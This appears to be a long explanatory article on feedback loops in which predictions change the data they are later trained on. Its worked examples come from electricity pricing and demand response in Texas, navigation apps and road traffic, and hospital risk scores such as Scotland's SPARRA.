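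The best split puts 2.75 GW of charging at three and 0.75 GW at one, so that demand is 40.75 GW in both hours. No single price forecast produces this split. If the forecast prices differ at all, every car picks the cheaper hour, and if they are equal, the cars have no reason to split in the right proportion. To get it, the operator could send different prices to different cars, schedule some of them directly, or have each car choose its hour at random with the right probabilities.

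Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new chargers to delay the start of charging by a random time, up to ten minutes by default. This keeps thousands of cars from starting to charge in the same second, but the delay is too short to keep them from all charging in the same hour.

In *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012) showed mathematically when such a system settles. In the simplest version of their model, the operator assumes that the next period's demand will equal the last period's, and sets the price at the cost of supplying one more unit. Consumers adjust their demand in response, and the new demand determines the next price.

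The outcome depends on the elasticities of demand and supply, which are the percentages by which consumption falls and generators' output rises when the price rises by 1%. In an example where supply has an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% change in demand changes the price by 2%. The price in this example is initially 10% too high.

- With a demand elasticity of 0.1, consumption falls by 1% below its balanced level, so the next price is 2% too low. The one after is 0.4% too high, and the disturbance dies out.
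- With a demand elasticity of 0.6, consumption falls by 6%, so the next price is 12% too low. The one after is 14.4% too high, and the swings grow.

Each deviation equals the previous one multiplied by minus the ratio of the two elasticities, which corresponds to b in the retraining equation. Roozbehani and colleagues allow for curved supply and demand, where the ratio varies with the price. They call its largest value the maximal relative price elasticity and prove that prices settle if it is below one. Prices may not settle if it is above one.

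Automatic devices make demand more elastic, so equipment sold to stabilize the grid can destabilize it. The danger is greatest when generation is scarce, because even a large price increase then produces little extra supply. But an operator who knew exactly how consumers respond could calculate the balancing price at once, and one who adjusted the forecast only partway each time would dampen the swings.

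### Forecasting the response to prices

Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016), in *Short-Term Forecasting of Price-Responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, estimate how consumers respond to electricity prices. Inverse optimization starts with the prices and the amounts consumers bought, and looks for preferences that would make those amounts the best choice. Ordinary optimization works in the other direction, using known preferences to calculate how much consumers should buy at a given price.

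A group of consumers can be modelled as one buyer with a minimum and a maximum load. Between the two limits, each block of power has a marginal utility, which is the most the group would pay for it. For example, a group might need at least 20 MW and value three further blocks of 10 MW at $120, $60 and $30 per megawatt-hour. At a price of $50 it buys the first two blocks and uses 40 MW. At $100 it buys only the first and uses 30 MW.

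Real consumers never fit such a scheme exactly, and finding the closest fit is computationally hard. Saez-Gallego and Morales replace that problem with two linear ones, which computers solve quickly. The first estimates the load limits and the second the marginal utilities. The limits and utilities can all vary with the weather and the time of day. Temperature matters because hot afternoons have both high prices and high consumption, so a model without it might predict that higher prices increase consumption.

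In simulations of heating and cooling systems in buildings, the method predicted their total load well, but this doesn't show that it would work on a live grid. The model also takes the price as given, although with many such buyers the price depends on their demand. To account for this, an operator would have to combine it with a model of supply and look for a price and a load that are consistent with each other.

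Retailers make it harder to estimate how demand responds to price. Charles River Associates examined 247 intervals in summer 2025 in which Texas retailers had turned down customers' devices by remote control. Reductions tended to be larger when prices were higher, but several were small despite high prices. The consultants suggest that some retailers had already bought their electricity at a fixed price and had less reason to react. A model whose only inputs are the market price and the weather can't account for those purchases.

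### Recorded cases

Remotely controlled devices in Texas have moved electricity demand to a bad time. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, studied about 30,000 homes in retailers' programmes, mostly with remotely controlled thermostats, on the four days with the highest net-load peak in June, July, August and September 2023. On 20 June, the homes used 25% less than their baseline between 4 and 5 p.m., but only 3.45% less between 7 and 8 p.m., when net load peaked. Across the four days, the average change per home in the net-peak hour ranged from a 1.25 kW reduction to a 0.48 kW increase over the baseline. ERCOT attributed the increase to programmes ending near the start of the hour, when the thermostats returned to their earlier settings.

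At 0.48 kW each, 30,000 homes come to about 14 MW, which is very little for a grid of ERCOT's size. Two million homes would come to almost 1,000 MW, just when the system has the least spare capacity. The retailers could avoid most of this by releasing the thermostats in groups over several hours.

Cryptocurrency mines react much faster. ERCOT's data from summer 2025 show that mines in West Texas cut their load almost immediately when prices spiked, and responded clearly at prices above $88 per megawatt-hour. If these cuts lowered the price enough to bring all the mines back, they could lead to the swings that Roozbehani and colleagues describe, but the data do not establish that this happens.

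Batteries and traders could overcorrect a grid imbalance within minutes. Shortly after activating balancing power, the Dutch grid operator TenneT publishes the amount so that companies can help correct the imbalance. If the grid is short by 200 MW and four companies each respond with 100 MW, the result is a surplus of 200 MW. When TenneT has to correct in both directions within the same quarter of an hour, it can apply separate prices for shortage and surplus, which makes a late response risky for the companies. A swing from shortage to surplus in the published data doesn't prove that traders caused it, because a gust of wind over the North Sea can have the same effect.

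### Which cuts the operator can see

When ERCOT itself orders a cut, it knows the time and the contracted amount but may still misjudge the effect. Its Emergency Response Service pays customers to be ready to reduce load, and mines made up 64% of the capacity ERCOT bought for December 2025 to March 2026. When ERCOT last used the service, on 6 September 2023, 60% of the participants had cut their load before the instruction came. If an operator subtracts the full contracted amount from a forecast that already reflects such cuts, it counts part of the reduction twice.

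ERCOT has less information about demand cuts that others arrange. It can ask the companies that own the local wires to use their load-management programmes, but its operators don't learn how many megawatts the companies cut. It estimates the effect of retailers' programmes afterwards, partly from an annual survey. A factory that switches off because it expects a 4CP interval doesn't have to tell anyone.

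When customers cut their electricity use because they expect a peak, the recorded load falls, and the feedback loop is hidden if nobody adds the cuts back to the load history. ERCOT's surveys and models of flexible loads have revealed part of the loop by showing that thousands of megawatts respond to expected peaks, but they don't measure how much less accurate a load forecast becomes when a team retrains the model on uncorrected data.

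The rules proposed by the Public Utility Commission of Texas would help with the measurement by requiring municipal utilities and cooperatives that have not opted into retail competition to give ERCOT access to billing-quality meter data for each very large customer. ERCOT would then know how much a mine in their areas used at the peak, but it would still have to estimate how much the mine would have used otherwise. That estimate is fairly easy for a mine that runs at a steady 100 MW whenever it is on, but much harder for a million air conditioners, whose use changes with the temperature.

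## Navigation apps: learning from traffic they have redirected

A navigation app such as Google Maps can measure traffic on a stretch of road by averaging the speeds of the phones running it there. The app uses these speeds to predict how long each route will take, and usually recommends the fastest. Drivers who follow the advice slow traffic on the road they join and speed it up on the road they leave, and the app then collects the new speeds from their phones.

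*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Google put into service to predict how long a route will take, after a separate system has proposed the route. The model divides roads into segments averaging 50 to 100 metres and joins about 20 of them into a supersegment, which follows a route that traffic typically takes. Each training example comes from one trip across a supersegment, and the label is the number of seconds the trip took.

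The model's inputs include average speeds and travel times for each two-minute window of the preceding 34 minutes. It also gets the average speeds and travel times for that hour and day of the week over the past 17 weeks, and fixed facts such as a segment's length and whether it is part of a highway. It is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected segments, so a jam on one segment can affect the predictions for its neighbours.

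Traffic may change before a driver reaches a road, so Google trains separate models for travel now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Suppose a driver will reach a supersegment in 12 minutes. The models predict that crossing it will take 3 minutes for someone who arrives in 10 minutes and 4 minutes for someone who arrives in 20. Google interpolates between the two and gets 3.2 minutes.

The new model replaced one that made a separate linear prediction for each segment. In cities such as Sydney, it produced over 40% fewer arrival-time predictions with errors above a set threshold.

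### Where redirected traffic enters the data

Google's recommendations can affect three parts of this model's data: the live speeds, the 17-week averages and the labels. The live speeds change within minutes and can make traffic swing back and forth even if nobody retrains the model. The averages change over months. If the app's advice raises the usual time on a road from 20 to 25 minutes, the average is only 21.2 minutes after four weeks and takes 17 weeks to reach 25. The labels change too, so a retrained model learns from trips that followed the earlier model's predictions.

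The labels don't include the counterfactual outcome, which here is how long the trip would have taken on the road the driver didn't take. That time also depends on how many other drivers get the same advice. The other road might have taken 19 minutes if the app had sent one driver there, but 25 if it had sent everyone.

### Two roads and 2,000 drivers

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to the city, and each takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. Of 2,000 commuters, 1,000 ignore the app's advice and split evenly between the roads. The other 1,000 take the road the app recommends, which is whichever was faster the day before. The app can measure both roads because the drivers who ignore its advice still have it running.

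If road A was faster yesterday, the app recommends it today, so A gets 1,500 drivers and takes 25 minutes, while road B gets 500 and takes 15. Tomorrow the app recommends B, and the times swap. The average trip takes 22.5 minutes, compared with 20 if each road had 1,000 drivers. Drivers who follow the app always take 25 minutes, because it sends them all to the road that was faster the day before, while those who ignore it take 20 on average.

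The loss grows with the square of the number of followers, assuming that everyone else still splits evenly:

| Drivers following the app | Drivers on the two roads | Travel times (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 1,100 and 900 | 21 and 19 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 and 500 | 25 and 15 | 22.5 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 and 0 | 30 and 10 | 30 |

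Averages can hide the alternation, because neither road's travel time on any day matches its average. Each road averages 20 minutes across days, so a model given only that figure would rate the two roads as equally good. If every trip is a training example, as in Google's model, the average for each road is 22.5 minutes, because three times as many drivers use it on its slow days.

A better forecast doesn't solve the problem if the app still gives everyone the same advice. If it predicted that A would take 25 minutes tomorrow, it would send its followers to B, and A would take 15. The drivers need different instructions from one another, as do the electric cars that all charge in the cheapest hour. The app could also move drivers gradually. If only 10% of the followers on the slower road switched each day, both roads would be within about 20 seconds of 20 minutes after a week, and would stay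 there.

### When traffic swings and when it settles

Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, studied such swings within a single journey. In their model, all drivers have the same origin and destination, know the current travel times, and can change route at every junction. The share of drivers choosing a road grows while that road is faster than the average of the alternatives and shrinks while it is slower.

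In the simplest case, cars arrive at a constant rate and choose between two identical highways, A and B. When both are congested, cars leave each one at its maximum rate, however many are waiting. If A is fuller than B, more and more drivers choose B. When the two are equally full, most arriving drivers still choose B, so B becomes fuller than A and the process reverses. Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that these swings neither grow nor die out. Without congestion, cars leave the fuller highway at a higher rate, which dampens the swings until traffic settles.

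Slow adjustment helped in the two-road example but causes the overshoot on the highways. The commuters start with empty roads every morning, whereas highway drivers react while the jam from earlier decisions is still there.

The same equations limit how long the swings can last. If cars arrive more slowly than the two highways together can release them, the jam shrinks and eventually clears. The result therefore fits a rush hour better than a whole day. However, Bianchin and Pasqualetti also simulated a network of seven highways without capacity limits, and its traffic kept swinging.

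They compared the model with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California on Friday, 6 March 2020, and judged the data consistent with the model. This is weak evidence that apps make real traffic swing, because data from one day on two freeways cannot separate the effect of apps from that of accidents, ordinary changes in demand, or drivers responding to traffic reports on the radio.

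The proposed remedy is to control how strongly drivers react, for example by changing how often the app updates its recommendations. In one version, drivers switch only when some road ahead is slower than it would be in balanced traffic, and the slower that road is, the faster they switch. This makes the traffic settle in the model, but the app would have to know the balanced travel times in advance, and these change with demand.

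Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, also study two routes, but some drivers follow the app while the rest split in fixed proportions. Each route can admit only a limited number of cars, but together they have room for everyone. They prove that traffic in this model always settles in a single stable state, which differs from Bianchin and Pasqualetti's result. A likely reason is that the split between the routes depends directly on current travel times in this model, but takes time to adjust in theirs.

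The stable state can still be inefficient. Suppose the routes can take 1,000 and 2,000 cars an hour, and 2,400 cars arrive. If half the drivers choose the smaller route, 1,200 try to enter it every hour and 200 of them join a growing queue, although the larger route has room for another 800. The queue forms before the routes divide, so it doesn't make either route look slower than the other. Toso and colleagues find that such inefficiency becomes likely when many drivers use the app and nearly all of them take the route it recommends.

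### Traffic concentration in three Italian cities

Apps can also crowd a few roads without any swings. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024, since revised). They estimated where people travel from GPS records of private cars and asked six services from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom for routes. For each service, they raised the share of drivers following its advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran every simulation ten times with different randomly chosen drivers.

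Route diversity here is the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses. As more drivers followed the app, diversity first rose by about 1% at most, then fell once the share of drivers following it passed roughly 25% to 50%. The table compares everyone following an app with nobody doing so, in heavy traffic. Its ranges cover the different services. Major roads make up about 6% of the network.

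| City | Fall in road segments used | Share of CO₂ emissions on major roads |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8% to 14.3% | from 17.6% to 36.3% |
| Milan | 3.8% to 6.9% | from 9.9% to 26.4% |
| Rome | 9.7% to 14.3% | from 26.0% to 33.7% |

Concentration did not always increase total emissions. In Milan's heavy traffic, Google Maps and the TomTom services reduced emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone followed the advice. In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers followed it, depending on the service. At high adoption, Bing Maps raised emissions in Rome by 9.1% and Google Maps by 2.2%, compared with when nobody used an app. The TomTom service that aims to save fuel followed much the same pattern as the others.

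Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the experiment on an artificial grid of identical roads. When all cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed the fastest route, even though the traffic was concentrated on fewer roads. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions stopped falling because the fastest routes met at the centre of the grid.

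The two roads can show why benefits might fade as more people follow an app. Suppose a closed lane adds ten minutes to road A. If 1,000 drivers still take each road, the trip takes 30 minutes on A and 20 on B, or 25 on average. If an app moves 250 drivers from A to B, the average falls to 24.4 minutes. If it keeps moving drivers until neither road is faster, 500 will have switched, both roads will take 25 minutes, and the average will be back where it started.

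How far the figures apply to real cities depends partly on how people drive without an app. The simulation multiplies each road's expected travel time by a random number between 1 and 5, then sends drivers without an app along the route that comes out fastest. This spreads them over many roads. Real drivers may instead keep to the main roads they know, in which case apps would concentrate traffic less than the simulation suggests. The results were similar when the random number's upper limit was 3 or 7, but those versions also spread drivers at random.

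The simulated apps also never reacted to the traffic they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates so that the services would use typical rather than live traffic conditions. The researchers expect a full feedback loop to make the concentration worse. It might, but with live speeds the services would also detect jams and route some drivers elsewhere.

This choice also excluded accidents and roadworks, where live information should help most. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing reduced travel time by 6.5% and CO₂ emissions by 1.7% on average. Both results can be right because the effect depends on the city, the amount of traffic and how many people follow the advice.

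### Roads the app rarely observes

The fall in route diversity also reduces data coverage. If 14% fewer segments carry any vehicle in the simulated rush hour, at least that many fewer can provide a fresh travel time.

Suppose roadworks increase the travel time on a road from 15 minutes to 30, and the app sends everyone along a 20-minute alternative. After the work ends, the app will have no data showing that the road is fast again until someone with a phone drives along it. An underrated road may therefore get no new data to correct the mistake, like an underrated video when a page has room for only one.

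Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model has an extreme case of this. Its drivers effectively imitate others who have found a faster route, so a faster road that nobody uses stays empty. But this state is unstable, because others will follow if even a few drivers use the road. Most real roads have some residents or delivery vans on them, so completely unused roads should be rare, but the app still has to receive data from those drivers.

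*Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2021) describes an app that learns travel times from its own subscribers, while other commuters rely on experience. A commuter without the app learns only about the route she drove that day. The app pools its subscribers' experience, so it usually has data on more routes than any one driver has. But Storch and colleagues find that subscribers and other commuters can end up on different routes. An app that got data only from its subscribers would then have little information about the routes everyone else was using.

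Google's model learns from all the roads in a region, which gives it some protection against missing data. It can estimate the travel time on a rarely used road from the road's length, its type and data from similar roads. That estimate would miss anything specific to the road, such as a new traffic light. Sensors in the road surface could reveal such errors because they count every vehicle, whether or not its driver uses an app. But the California sensors that Bianchin and Pasqualetti used are on freeways, and the roads with the fewest phones are more likely to be small streets.

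### Accurate predictions of slow traffic

Congestion caused by apps is a different problem from declining prediction accuracy, because an app can predict traffic perfectly while its advice makes everyone slower. A classic example is Braess' paradox, in which a new road lengthens every trip.

Suppose six drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes for every car on it, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus one for every car. With three cars on each route, a trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. The city then opens a link between the two narrow roads, which takes 10 minutes plus one for every car and creates a third route along both narrow roads. If two cars take each of the three routes, each narrow road carries four cars, and every trip takes 92 minutes. A driver who switched routes alone would take even longer, so no one has a reason to switch,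 and all six trips remain nine minutes longer than before.

In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) tested whether better information would prevent the paradox. They simulated individual cars on a network of the same shape, with drivers who relied either on their own past trips or on information like that from a navigation app. With both kinds of information, traffic reached a state where no driver could gain by switching routes, and the paradox still occurred.

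In the six-car example, an app that correctly predicted 92 minutes for every route would be performatively stable. Nothing in its data would show that the trips could take 83 minutes.

Conversely, an app's estimates for the roads it avoids could become outdated while the roads it recommends still have plenty of room. Its users would lose time without causing a jam, and the company might not notice, because it can check its predicted arrival times only on routes that somebody drove.

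The simulations of swings, queues and concentration measure traffic, so they can't show whether a company's own model gets worse when it learns from trips it has influenced. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues report that the new model predicts better than the old one in Sydney, but this doesn't answer the question either, because Google Maps was already influencing traffic before the change. A direct test would compare a model trained on trips that followed Google's advice with one trained on trips that didn't, and check both on randomly chosen routes.

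### Including the app's own routes in the forecast

Ordinary traffic forecasts leave out where a navigation app is about to send its users, even though the app has this information. *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using it. According to the paper, current systems predict traffic from past records and then find the best route for each driver separately. If thousands of people leave the same place for the same destination at the same time, such a system sends them all the same way. Changing the routes also changes the historical patterns on which the predictions rely.

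Their system would work in rounds:

1. It plans a route for every driver and counts how many cars will be on each road at each moment.
2. A simulation converts these numbers into travel times.
3. The system finds the congested roads, gives some of the drivers on them new routes, and simulates the traffic again.

For the second step, they suggest a standard formula from traffic engineering, in which

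travel time = time on an empty road × (1 + σ × (flow/capacity)^β).

Here σ sets the size of the delay, and β, usually between 2 and 4, sets how steeply the delay rises as the road fills. With σ = 0.15 and β = 4, a road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at capacity and 34 minutes at twice its capacity. Li and colleagues propose learning these parameters for different kinds of road, or replacing the formula with a small trained model.

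The simulation has to be fast enough to use while people are driving. On a map of Beijing with 774,660 road segments, the method added 200,000 new routes to a million existing ones in about 30 seconds, whereas simulating all the routes again took several minutes. In preliminary tests, rerouting 30% of drivers in each round reduced total travel time fastest but was very unstable, and rerouting 1% or fewer was slow. Rerouting 10% gave the best balance and reached the lowest total travel time after eight to ten rounds. This resembles the gradual switching between the two roads, except that the system can test the changes in a simulation before redirecting any drivers.

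Li and colleagues also tested the method against the same simulation, so these results do not show how well it would predict real traffic. They defend this choice on the grounds that real data are scarce and cannot cover situations that have never occurred. But their forecast depends on how many drivers follow the app's advice and what everyone else does. If the forecast is based on 1,000 drivers taking a side road and only 600 do, it will be wrong for both the side road and the road the app diverts them from. To correct for this, the company would have to log the recommended route as well as the route driven, and learn how often drivers follow its advice.

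Google has tested a simpler form of coordination on real roads in ten major US cities, in an experiment published in *Nature Cities* as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. Google directed a small fraction of trips so as to disperse traffic, and reports measurably higher driving speeds and lower emissions citywide. This is much more direct evidence that an app can relieve congestion than a simulation provides, though it comes from the company that runs the app. The experiment tested a change to the recommendations, so it does not measure how much the ordinary recommendations had concentrated traffic.

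Dispersing trips could also improve the data. When the app sends a driver along a road it would normally avoid, it records a new travel time for that road, which may correct an outdated estimate. But her trip may take longer than it would have on the usual route, while everyone else benefits from the less crowded roads and the better data.

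## Hospital risk scores: treatment that changes the outcome being predicted

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome, such as dying in intensive care or needing an emergency admission within a year. Doctors use the score to decide who gets extra care. The patient's health record then shows what happened, and developers use these records to label the training data for the next version of the score. Nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under different care.

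### When treatment works

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explain in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the outcomes in later data may change when doctors respond to a model's predictions. The more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

Suppose a score correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of dying and another 100 a 10% risk. Without extra care, 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would die. Doctors treat the high-risk group, which lowers its risk to 10%, so 10 people die in each group. The treatment has saved 30 lives, but the score's 40% estimate now seems far too high for the patients it helped.

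Developers usually check a score's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates, so a score is well calibrated if about 40% of the patients given a 40% risk have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the score separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random patient who had the outcome got a higher score than a random patient who didn't, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, the treatment lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.50.

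Treatment usually prevents only some of the predicted deaths, so the rest still appear in the records. This partial effect is easy to mistake for ordinary drift, such as a change in the kinds of patients who come to the hospital. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting the model may not be the best response. They recommend including the treatments in the model and monitoring its performance closely.

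### When doctors withhold treatment

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis because the treatment is scarce or its side effects seem too severe to justify a few more weeks of life. If withholding it is the wrong decision, the patient's poor outcome can still make the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem mathematically.

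The main example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A cancer centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. It then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

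Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Before the centre used the model, 100 of the 200 patients survived, and the model's AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, 80 survive, and the AUC is 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre stopped treating patients whom radiotherapy could have helped.

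A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the centre responds by retraining, the new model will correctly predict 20%, and the centre will keep withholding the treatment, so the 20 extra deaths will continue even though the new model is both well calibrated and performatively stable.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove their results for a simple case with one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. They assume that doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment, that afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and that the mix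 of patients stays the same. If the treatment raises the probability of the outcome in one group and doesn't lower it in the other, the model is self-fulfilling. If the outcome is survival and doctors used to treat everyone, the model is also harmful whenever the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it.

A rising AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

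| Patients treated after deployment | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | None | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with good prospects | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with good prospects | All | Harm | Benefit |

These conditions don't include the model's accuracy on old records, so even excellent validation results don't guarantee that using the model will help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it cannot have changed anyone's outcome.

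In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, in some cases with an AUC increase of more than 0.1. The experiments show that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how common it is. Past treatment in a real hospital also varies from patient to patient, so a monitoring team can't simply look up its case in the table. However, some clinical tools are already used to treat patients with a poor prognosis less aggressively. The paper's example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients unlikely to benefit.

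### Refitting after doctors have acted

A score that prompts effective treatment creates a different problem when developers refit it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* describes the problem in terms of what each version estimates:

- The original score estimates the risk of a patient with certain inputs.
- The refitted score estimates the risk of a patient with the same inputs after doctors have seen the original score and acted on it.

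If the refitted score replaces the original, doctors no longer see the warning that had led them to lower the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug, which gives them a 30% risk over the coming year, compared with 10% if they stop. In January, doctors see the high scores and take 750 of them off the drug. Of these, 75 have an emergency admission, as do 75 of the 250 who still take it. The developers refit the score using the inputs from January, when all 1,000 were taking the drug, and the outcomes from the rest of the year. The new score gives such patients a 15% risk. If that isn't high enough to worry the doctors, they leave the next 1,000 patients on the drug, and 300 have an emergency admission.

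The new score underestimates the risk because it uses inputs from before the doctors acted. A second set of inputs from February would show that most patients had stopped taking the drug. But doctors may also respond in ways the data do not include, such as calling a patient more often.

The paper proves that if developers repeat this every year using only the latest data, the scores either settle or end up alternating between two values forever. The proof assumes that each new score perfectly estimates the risk under the previous one, and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way and do more when it is higher. A higher score this year then means a lower score next year, as with a negative b in the retraining table. The scores settle if the doctors' response is weak enough. If it is too strong, the scores alternate, but the swings can't keep growing because a risk can't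 go below 0% or above 100%.

Even scores that settle can be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk without extra care, and every ten points on the score prompt enough care to lower the risk by five percentage points. Retraining moves the score from 40% to 20%, then 30%, then 25%, and it eventually settles at about 27%. That score correctly predicts the patient's risk with the care it prompts, but it doesn't show how much he needs that care. The paper gives a counterexample showing that using such a score to allocate limited resources does not always make the best use of them.

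Refitting can also make a better method look worse. In one of the paper's simulations, a crude score that assigns everyone one of only two risks has an average error of 0.124. Logistic regression, a more flexible model, has an error of 0.056 when nobody intervenes, but its error is 0.197 when it is trained on records from patients whom doctors treated according to the crude score. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might keep the crude score.

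One remedy is to calculate no score for a randomly chosen group of patients and train the next version on them. The group must be large enough for training, but its members lose any benefit of the score. Another is to keep the original score in use and treat the refitted one as an addition. In the drug example, doctors would first act on the original 30%. The refitted 15% would then correctly describe the patients' average remaining risk, and doctors could use it to decide on further care. The paper calls this successive adjuvancy and warns that its cost can grow without limit, because each new version adds more interventions to the existing ones. (The published version leaves this part out, and it has not gone through peer review.)

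### SPARRA in Scotland

Several of the same researchers helped develop SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that doctors use across Scotland. It predicts whether a person will have an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the entire population. Scores range from 1 to 99, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer preventive care.

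SPARRA has been in use since 2006, and the parameters of version 3 have stayed fixed since its introduction in 2012. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) presents version 4, trained on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. The label is an emergency admission or death within a year. Labelling people who died without reaching hospital as "no admission" would have trained the model to treat those deaths as a good outcome.

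GPs could see version 3 scores throughout the years that supplied the training data for version 4. If a risk factor gave patients high scores and their GPs responded with closer follow-up, some of those patients will have avoided admission, and the factor will look less dangerous in the new data. Liley and colleagues warn that replacing version 3 with version 4 could therefore divert care from people who need it.

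The proposed solution is to show GPs the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient 30 and version 4 gives her 15 because earlier patients like her got good care, the GP still sees 30. If version 4 detects a risk that version 3 missed, the GP sees the new, higher score. This makes the scores slightly less accurate, because the higher of two scores overestimates some patients' risk.

The method protects patients only if version 3 is free of the problem. Earlier versions had been in use for about six years when Public Health Scotland introduced version 3, so they may have affected its training data too. A version 5 would also be trained on data from patients whose GPs had responded to the combined score.

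On test data, version 4 has an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The 50,000 people with the highest version 4 scores included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores. But some of this advantage may come from the feedback loop. If GPs prevented admissions among people with high version 3 scores, those scores count as errors, while version 4 can learn to predict that such people will avoid admission.

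Nobody knows how large this effect is. Liley and colleagues describe it as a potential hazard and do not estimate how many admissions version 3 prevented. Scotland doesn't collect most GP records centrally, apart from prescriptions, so the developers couldn't see what GPs did after looking at a score. That also makes it hard to follow Lenert and colleagues' advice to include the treatments in the model.

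Public Health Scotland can at least avoid frequent retraining. Liley and colleagues trained a model once, with data up to May 2014, and tested it at five later dates up to May 2017. Its accuracy did not fall significantly, as long as they recalculated each person's score from up-to-date inputs. They therefore planned to recalculate version 4 scores every month while leaving the model unchanged. However, version 3 was in use at all those dates, so if it had a steady influence on admissions, the tests would not have shown this as a decline in accuracy.

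### Several models in one intensive care unit

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when hospitals retrain and combine such models. Belli (2023) reports in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* that the data came from 130,000 critical-care admissions at two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during the first five days in intensive care.

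I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

- A hospital uses a model that predicts deaths and then retrains it. After one round of retraining, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury and then creates a new model that predicts deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
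- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports the losses at a fixed sensitivity (recall) of 90%. If 900 of 1,000 patients survive, the model raises 180 false alarms at a specificity of 80% and 360 at 60%.

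Vaid and colleagues explain that successful treatment weakens the link between how ill patients are on arrival and how likely they are to die. If doctors save more of the sickest patients, the retraining data include very ill people among both the survivors and the dead. The retrained model then has to flag more of the survivors to keep flagging 90% of deaths.

In the second scenario, the death model had never influenced anyone's care before it was trained, but the kidney model had already changed the data. This is also a hidden feedback loop in Sculley and colleagues' sense, because the two systems affect each other's data through the patients. A team that checked only its own model's history would not detect the problem.

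The patients were real, but the researchers simulated the effects of the warnings, so these percentages don't measure how much any working hospital model has deteriorated. Lower specificity also doesn't always mean that a model has become less useful, because a warning that saves a patient's life is counted as a false alarm.

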